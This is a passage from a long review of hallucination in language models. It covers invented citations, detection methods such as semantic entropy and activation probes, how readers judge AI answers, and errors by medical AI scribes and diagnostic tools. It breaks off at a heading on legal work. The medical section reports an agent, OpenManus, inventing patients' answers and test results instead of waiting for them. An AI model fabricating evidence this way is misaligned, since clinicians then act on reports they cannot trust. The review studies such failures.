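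The "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented links. It gave an average of 113 links per question, about 15 of them invented, so a long list of references doesn't show that the sourcing was careful.

Simple software can remove most broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

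A working link shows that a page exists, but somebody has to read the page to check that it supports the claim. Current assistants do worst at citing pages that support their claims. In the HalluHard tests, cited sources often did not support the claims, even with web search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that only 40–68% of the citations from three AI search engines were accurate. Among deep research systems, the share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for the worst system.

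A claim can be true even when its citation does not support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims rested on pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored almost as well for factuality (3.33) as claims that the adjacent citation supported (3.47). But readers have to search for the evidence again because the answer does not identify those pages.

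### Where a long report goes wrong

Deep research systems divide the work among several components, each of which runs a language model. One summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from player to player. They sampled sentences from each component of three leading open-source systems and compared them with the material that component had received. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

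Components that summarised one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In the third system, Nvidia's AI-Q, a component summarised all the documents from a search together, and 62.0% of its sentences had mistakes. The systems used different models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of combining documents. But only 3.8% of AI-Q's short verbatim extracts had mistakes, which suggests that mistakes arise when a model rewrites and merges its sources.

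The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited material and gave it original extracts instead of notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by about 5 percentage points, a modest gain given the systems' many faults. The evaluation method is approximate, since its verdicts matched those of human judges on 76% of 50 sentences.

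### Measuring agreement in meaning

If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it is likely to give a different date each time it is asked. Software can therefore find doubtful answers by repeating a question and comparing the answers, without consulting any source. The comparison is difficult because a model can also word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are different strings of tokens with the same meaning.

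Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to judge whether each answer implied the other. Two answers went into the same group only if the implication held in both directions. In the simpler version of the method, the semantic entropy is

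SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. Suppose that software asks a model for a birthday ten times:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 3 July every time | 0 |
| 3 July nine times, 15 June once | 0.33 |
| 3 July five times, 15 June three times, 1 January twice | 1.03 |
| Ten different dates | 2.30 |

In the third row, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2). A developer sets a cutoff, perhaps 0.5, and has the assistant abstain or warn the user when an answer's entropy exceeds it. For a longer text, the software splits it into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions.

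Farquhar and colleagues scored the method by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The models tested, such as Llama 2, date from 2023. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated the answers as conflicting.

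### Errors that a model repeats

A model that has learned a popular myth may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy of its answers is then zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They call these errors confabulations, although other researchers use that word for errors that persist.

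Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They classed an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all matched the model's most likely answer in meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is about chance or worse. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, which selects errors on which the samples agree. A more informative result is that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A method that looks for disagreement may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

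In long answers, one invention can also lead to others. Once a model has written that someone studied at a university they never attended, it predicts the next sentences from text that includes this claim, and it may go on to invent a thesis and a supervisor. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) separated the first invention in a run from those immediately after it. In four small Qwen3 models, the later inventions were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. The study has a single author and covers only open models, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to the largest commercial ones.

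### Detectors and second models

Another kind of detector uses the model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the probability that a token belongs to an invented name, date or citation:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a list of numbers that represents the model's activity at that token, w and b are weights set during training, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can flag an invented name while the model is still writing. By contrast, a program that checks facts against the web may split one sentence into tens of claims and run several searches for each.

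On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87, a more elaborate version scored 0.90, and a form of semantic entropy adapted to long answers scored 0.71. These scores depend on labels from Claude, which searched the web to decide which names and dates were real. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names and dates. Detectors of this general type did poorly on the questions about pairs of similar scientists, where every name in the answer was real.

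Tan and colleagues found that probes, too, were less accurate on self-consistent errors. A probe trained on one set of questions and tested on another scored between 0.69 and 0.79. The researchers then ran each answer through a second model and combined a probe on that model with the original one, which raised the range to 0.79–0.88. This works because different models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The gain was largest when the second model was bigger and came from a different developer.

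Checking an answer with a different model is more useful than asking the same model again, but it doesn't replace evidence, since two models that learned from the same mistaken web pages can agree on a falsehood. Checks that probe a model's internal activity are mostly up to developers, because users of commercial chatbots cannot inspect that activity.

### How readers judge an answer

Readers have to catch any errors the software misses, but they usually see only the finished prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge accuracy from the prose alone. UC Irvine (2025) summarised the main result of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, as a general tendency to overestimate the accuracy of model outputs.

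In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could not look anything up. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, their estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60 at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities thus contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

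A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted the longer explanations more but were no better at telling which answers were right, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. These models are now old, and newer ones are right more often, but the effect of length comes from the readers rather than the model.

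Citations can have the same effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search answers to 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Adding references raised trust just as much when the references were broken or invented as when they were valid. Participants could click the links, and those who saw references clicked more. People who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them.

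Access to an AI assistant may also make people less likely to check facts. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people with access to AI checked facts less when answering medical questions, and did worse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice become less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, among both clinicians and the public.

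### Does stating uncertainty help?

Expressions of uncertainty can help people judge a model's answers if the wording matches the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates of the models' accuracy accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

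However, the participants' own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they needed a source to consult as well as a warning that the model's answer was doubtful.

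Li and Aral got a less favourable result when they coloured passages according to the model's certainty. Highlighting reduced trust, and they conclude that it does so whether the model's confidence is high or low. Their design does not fully support this conclusion, because the highlighted answers had either only orange marks, for low certainty, or both orange and green marks, but never only green, for high certainty. Trust fell less with both colours, so the green marks may have increased trust while the orange ones lowered it by more.

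General warnings seem less effective than warnings about a specific claim. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found disclaimers ineffective even among technically literate people, but it had only 52 respondents and did not record whether they had read the disclaimers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a more telling study, in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not stop specific false statements from influencing their reasoning. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check.

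### Generalising from a few good answers

People can't check every answer a model gives, so they decide where to rely on it based on the answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

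This kind of inference works fairly well with people, because someone who can do advanced economics can usually do arithmetic. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants predicted other people's performance well but were much worse at predicting a language model's. In one case, after Llama 2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly, people expected it to get a simple sum right, but it got the sum wrong.

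Vafa and colleagues also argue that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high, because people trust them too much. GPT-4 scored highest of eight models when users would rely on an answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, and lowest when they required 99%. The evidence is thin, because the best and worst models differed by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the 99% level, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs with a program trained on the survey responses.

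The basic finding that people extrapolate poorly is more secure, and it applies to how they check citations. Someone might open three links, find three real pages and assume that the rest of the report is sound. This only tests whether those three sources exist, and current assistants are more likely to cite a real source that does not support the claim than to invent one.

### How many errors survive a review

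Suppose that a report has 100 citations, each with a 2% chance of being false, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the false ones. For any one citation, the chance that it is false and the reviewer misses it is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. The chance that at least one false citation remains is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰ = 33%

| Review | Chance that a false citation remains |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| One reviewer who catches 80% | 33% |
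| One reviewer who catches 95% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% | 8% |

A catch rate of 95% is at the top of the range that Basu and Huynh give for how much human oversight reduces hallucination, and it comes from a handful of healthcare studies. The figure for two reviewers is optimistic, because a citation that convinces one will probably convince the other. If the second reviewer misses everything the first misses, the chance stays at 33%.

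Spot checks are much weaker. If two of the 100 citations are false and a reviewer checks ten at random without error, the reviewer has an 81% chance of missing both.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A common objection to these tools is that checking their output takes longer than doing the work by hand. This depends on the number of claims and how long each takes to check. Suppose a report would take six hours to write unaided, and an assistant drafts it in ten minutes. If the draft has 100 citations and each takes five minutes to verify, checking alone takes more than eight hours. With 30 citations, drafting and checking together take under three hours, which leaves time to correct some errors.

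The objection is strongest when a reviewer can verify a claim only by repeating the research behind it, such as by reading a long document to confirm that it contains no exception to a rule. It applies least to answers that are hard to produce but easy to check, such as a book title that a library catalogue can confirm. Software can also weaken the objection by reducing the reviewer's work. A program can remove dead links before the reviewer starts reading, and an assistant can quote the relevant passage beside each claim so that there is less to read.

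Some claims are not worth checking. If a check takes five minutes, 2% of claims are false and the reviewer catches 80% of those, then catching one error takes about 5 / (0.02 × 0.8) minutes, or just over five hours. That is too long for a wrong date in a pub quiz but very little for a wrong dose of a dangerous drug. An assistant therefore saves the most time where errors matter least. In high-stakes work, users who do the checks save time only if the claims are few or quick to verify.

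## Errors in medicine

False statements can enter a patient's care through the medical record, a doctor's reasoning or a chatbot's advice to the patient. Errors in records have the widest effect, because later decisions depend on the records and clinics already use language models to write them. An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to check and sign. The National Health Service (NHS) in England uses 27 different scribes, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

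### Words that nobody said

Errors can occur during transcription, before a clinical note exists. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on 13,140 short recordings in 2023. In 187 of them (1.4%), it added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these additions were potentially harmful, such as invented violence or health conditions. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a description of softened butter in one run and an egg wash in the next. The researchers used such differences between runs to find the invented text, an approach similar to using semantic entropy to check written answers.

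Whisper produced more false text when recordings contained long pauses, which are common in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, still produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. That figure does not apply to whole consultations, which are mostly speech, but a doctor may be silent for minutes while examining a patient. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can spread to those models.

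The usual measure of transcription quality can hide these errors. Word error rate is

WER = (S + I + D) / N

where S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words the person actually said. Suppose a patient says 200 words. A transcript that gets four unimportant words wrong has an error rate of 2%, and so does a perfect transcript with "I take methadone daily" added at the end.

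In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that six commercial speech recognition services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for other speakers. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the gap may have changed since.

Some mishearings are too absurd to do much harm. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). Mistaking one drug for a similar-sounding one is more dangerous because the error looks plausible. Stanciuc reports that Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, described such a case in August 2026.

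### From conversation to note

A scribe can also write a false note from an accurate transcript. In a test consultation from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a clinician suggested a thumb spica, which is a rigid splint, but then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe missed the correction and recorded the splint as applied, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). Fox and Markham's team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and recorded 618 findings of error, some of which concern the same mistake.

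Real patients have found similar errors. In one of Healthwatch's cases, the scribe left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", which means no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The patient was told they had the damage. Another scribe recorded an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found invented drug use in a medical letter.

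In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, and doctors checked all 12,999 sentences for hallucinations. They found 191 hallucinated sentences (1.47%). Of these, 43% were fabrications, 30% wrongly negated a fact, 17% mixed up unrelated topics and 10% invented a cause. The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

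The doctors also found that the notes had left out 1,712 clinically relevant sentences, or 3.45%. This percentage has a different denominator, the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, so it is misleading to compare it directly with the 1.47%. Counting errors per note is clearer:

| | Per note | Major, per note |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 3.80 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a clinician reading the note has to remember what is missing.

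### Why the published rates differ so much

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this range could come from whether researchers count sentences or whole notes. The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged about 29 sentences. At that length, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 35% of notes contain a hallucination if the errors were independent, and fewer if they cluster.

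Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits. 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and only 33% had no errors of any kind. Most of the errors were minor. Their average score for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7, and only three had the potential for permanent harm or worse.

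The instructions given to the model matter too. Asgari and colleagues tried different ones on sets of 25 notes:

| Instructions | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 |
| Structured prompt with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 |
| Fixed form for each of the patient's problems | 2 | 0 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 |

Listing the facts first adds a second rewriting step, and each rewrite can lose or change information. The best results in the table are probably too optimistic, because the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes such software, and they improved the prompts on the same kind of mock consultation that they used for testing.

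*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 AI-written notes from their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the AI scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another said to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. In 5.3% of the notes, an error carried a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected.

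Newer tests still find errors. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, five scribes missed or misrecorded an average of 26.3% of the key facts in simulated visits, and about three quarters of these errors were omissions. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including false drug allergies and blood pressure readings. This figure does not measure how many notes contained hallucinations, and most of the staff who had seen them did not call them frequent.

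### Are human notes any better?

Clinicians also make mistakes in notes. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript. Their notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. An AI scribe that makes errors may therefore still be an improvement, especially if it saves a tired doctor from writing notes in the evening.

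There is some evidence of such benefits. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial of two scribes in which some measures of burnout improved, although both scribes still made clinically significant errors. The Dutch-speaking cardiologists whose scribe wrote about plant care estimated that it reduced documentation time by about 30% per visit. According to *For the record*, a review of the technology, assessors often prefer AI-drafted notes for their organisation and thoroughness, qualities that could also make a false sentence harder to notice.

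A doctor who writes a note chooses each sentence and may notice a gap while writing, but when an AI scribe drafts the note, the doctor has to check it against a fading memory of the conversation. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that scribes most often left out social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms the patient had reported, and recommends that clinicians check these first.

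### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning?

A model can also make errors when the patient record it is given is complete and correct. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish hallucinations caused by missing knowledge from those caused by faulty reasoning. According to the summary in Heydari and Alavi's *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), more than 64% came from faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 97.9%, while MedGemma, a specialised medical model, scored 61.9%. Prompting models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations.

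The 64% is only a rough estimate. Heydari and Alavi note that the raters agreed only moderately and that the detailed analysis covered 20 cases. MedGemma may have done worse because it is a much smaller model, so the comparison does not show that medical training is useless.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 checked real patients' medication lists for drug interactions. Standard drug-checking software found 280 clinically relevant interactions, and GPT-4 found 80. For one dangerous kind, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, the software found 85 and GPT-4 found 8. When the researchers asked specifically about that kind, GPT-4 found 19. The model apparently had information about the extra 11 that it hadn't used in its first answer, but it still missed 66 even when asked directly.

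Artsi and colleagues also describe a test on more than 2,400 real hospital cases of abdominal pain, in which models received results gradually and had to request examinations. Clinicians diagnosed 88–93% of cases correctly, and the best model was 16 to 25 percentage points behind. It often failed to order necessary tests, and its answers changed with the order of the information. The models in that study are several generations old. But in newer work by Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, 15 models had a median score above 80% on medical exam questions. When the researchers deliberately altered the questions the models had answered correctly, the models failed most of them.

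AI agents can invent the evidence they use to make a diagnosis. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested an agent called OpenManus, which had to question a simulated patient and order tests before making a diagnosis. It often made up the patient's answers or the test results instead of waiting for them, doing so 728 times in 214 cases. A second model blocked 532 of these inventions, but the remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases. A version with medical instructions and tools reduced that share to 36.0%.

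Models can also hallucinate when they read scans. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, several general-purpose chatbots described findings that were not in the image in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments. Adding information about the patient lowered the rate from 81.4% to 67.4%. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate, 51.7%, but it is now an old model.

### One false detail in a case

Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short case descriptions, each containing one invented test, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. The models accepted and elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and settings. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* cites the 82% figure as a reason for concern about cognitive assessments, where a false score could change the apparent stage of the disease.

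In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman has chest pain after a viral infection. Her electrocardiogram is normal, and her record lists "raised serum marvenin", the result of a test that does not exist. A doctor asks a language model to interpret the results.

1. The model reads "raised serum" followed by an unfamiliar name. In medical text, such a phrase nearly always refers to a real substance, and an explanation of the result usually follows.
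2. The model writes that marvenin is a marker of inflammation in the heart muscle. The claim fits the viral infection and the chest pain, so it sounds reasonable.
3. The model now has its own explanation in the prompt. It recommends a heart scan and a repeat marvenin test in six hours.

A cautious model would have flagged the test as unfamiliar at step 2 and prompted the user to check the name. Omar and colleagues found that a prompt telling models to use only clinically validated information lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Retrieval can also help. Heydari and Alavi describe a urology system that looked up the made-up disease "Aadhises", identified it as not real and declined to answer.

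False details can also enter a medical record by accident. If an AI scribe mistranscribes the name of a test and the doctor signs the note, the next model to process the record will be given a false detail. A plausible explanation from that model could then make the scribe's mistake look more credible.

### Advice to the public

Most tests of health chatbots use prepared questions. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, for example, tested each chatbot with 108 questions about heart failure and had reviewers check all 432 answers against a clinical guideline. This method can find false statements, but it cannot show whether a worried person would ask the right question or understand the reply.

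Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK to test whether language models help people make medical decisions. Each participant read a description of a medical situation and decided what might be wrong and what kind of help to seek, such as a GP or an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they chose the right kind of help no more often than the control group.

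The models' knowledge did not reach participants through conversation. Participants left out important symptoms, and models gave a mix of good and bad suggestions that participants could not tell apart. This can happen without hallucination, because a true answer to an incomplete description can mislead a patient as badly as a false one. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but a higher exam score would not show that they do.

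Dedicated health assistants have since appeared, including ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, varying details such as the patient's background. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. Here too the researchers wrote the messages, so the study measures the assistant's judgement rather than how its advice affects users.

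The best-known case of harm is less clear than many accounts suggest. In 2025, doctors in Seattle reported on a 60-year-old man who came to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations after replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is poisonous in such amounts. The man said he had read about the harms of salt and had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet.

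The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody knows what he asked, which version he used or whether the chatbot warned him. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been true but dangerously incomplete. The case shows that this kind of harm is possible, but it does not show how common it is.

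### The same case, a different patient

Advice can also depend on who the patient is. In a second 2025 study, published in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, some real and some simulated. According to Artsi and colleagues, each case appeared with 32 different demographic profiles but the same clinical details. This produced more than 1.7 million answers, or about six for every combination of model, case and profile.

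Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically justified. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often recommended basic tests or none for those described as having a low or middle income. Neither a model's size nor whether it was open or proprietary predicted how biased it was.

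Some differences in care between patients are legitimate. A homeless patient, for example, may need a different discharge plan. Doctors usually mention a patient's circumstances because they are relevant, so a model may treat a label such as "homeless" as a hint. But that does not explain why a wealthier patient with the same symptoms should be more likely to get a scan. These errors harm patients, since one may get an unnecessary procedure while another misses a necessary test.

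Other studies broadly agree that medical models show demographic bias. Artsi and colleagues cite a review in which 22 of 24 studies found measurable bias. They also describe EquityGuard, which reduced disparities by 28–32% by separating the relevant information in a prompt from demographic details. However, Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable differences in triage when they changed only patients' names. These results can both be right, because Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and a name is a much weaker signal than the explicit labels that medical records often contain.

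### What success in simulations leaves open

The strongest evidence for medical AI comes from diagnosis. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

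These differences are large, and the system had to decide what to ask, which addresses a common criticism of exam questions. A patient with a rare disease who has already seen several doctors could benefit greatly from such a tool. But a simulated patient answers from a written file, while real patients forget, contradict themselves and describe symptoms vaguely. The people in the Oxford study could not pass on even a clear written description.

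Hard published cases also differ from a clinic's usual patients because each has a diagnosis worth publishing. Suppose a tool detects 95% of cases of a serious disease and wrongly flags 5% of people who don't have it. If everyone tested has the disease, the tool is right 95% of the time. But among 1,000 ordinary patients, 10 of whom have the disease, it flags 9 or 10 of those 10 and about 50 people who don't have it. Only about 16% of its warnings are correct, and the false ones may lead to worry, cost and risky tests.

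Evidence from real clinics is rarer. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that ran in the background during consultations and warned clinicians of possible mistakes. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits, independent physicians who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study found no significant difference in how many patients said they felt better. Evidence of this kind is still more relevant, because clinicians were deciding how to respond to warnings during real visits. They made the first judgement, and the tool checked their work.

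### When clinicians defer to the model

Errors can be harder to catch when a tool is usually right. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this effect, known as automation bias, in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed training in AI. Each could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. Half of the physicians had error-free recommendations, and this group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and this group scored 73.3%.

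The trial is small, and the physicians worked on written cases with no patient at risk. But it directly tests the usual safeguard, and it weakens the argument that training will be enough. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) argues in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that many failures of medical AI stem from users who do not know how to judge its output. She presents this as a hypothesis and notes that no validated test of the skill exists. The physicians in Pakistan had more training than most, and the planted errors still misled them.

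Clinicians can also underuse good advice. Artsi and colleagues describe a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model scored about 90% on its own. A clinician and a model together may therefore be less accurate than the better of the two alone. The result depends on whether clinicians can tell which advice to follow, and neither trial suggests that they do this well.

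In the Davis pilot, clinicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. This does not prove they were careless, since 68% of the notes in the quality review had nothing wrong with them. The risk comes from the number of notes. The pilot produced 7,545 in two months, and at the rate of potentially serious errors found in the review, about 400 would have contained one. If the physicians caught 80% of those, about 80 would have remained in patients' records.

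### What regulators require

How much evidence regulators require for a tool depends mainly on whether it is a medical device. Stanciuc reports that Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has not classed AI scribes as medical devices, so makers do not have to prove their safety and effectiveness before hospitals use them. The agency published guidance in August 2026, but England has no national oversight of the tools. The examples of the splint, the Prozac and the missing "null" show that scribes also interpret what people said, whereas the argument for this approach is that they only write it down.

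American law relies more on the clinician. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance further to allow some tools that offer a single recommendation rather than a list of options. However, the trial in Pakistan suggests that clinicians may miss errors in a recommendation even when they are able to review it.

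Artsi and colleagues add that it is still unclear whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is liable when a model's recommendation harms someone. In practice, the clinician signs the note. A fairer arrangement would also require developers to report error rates by type and hospitals to check samples of signed notes against recordings, since neither patients nor individual doctors can see how often an AI scribe fails.

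Errors in medical records may soon reach doctors in other countries. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou explains that under the European Health Data Space, a regulation that took effect in 2025, EU countries must be able to exchange patient summaries from March 2029 and hospital discharge reports from March 2031. A doctor abroad will then be able to see a patient's allergies in an emergency. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe with a camera got 2% of 2,160 details wrong, and one of these errors was to record an allergy to prawns as no known allergies.

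## Errors in legal work

A legal brief, the written argument that a party files with a court, is in principle easier to check than an AI scribe's medical note. A clinician checking a note often has to rely on memory, while anyone with a good legal database can look up the sources cited in a brief. Even so, courts around the world have dealt with established or suspected AI errors in more than 2,000 cases since 2023.

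### Why legal citations are easy to invent

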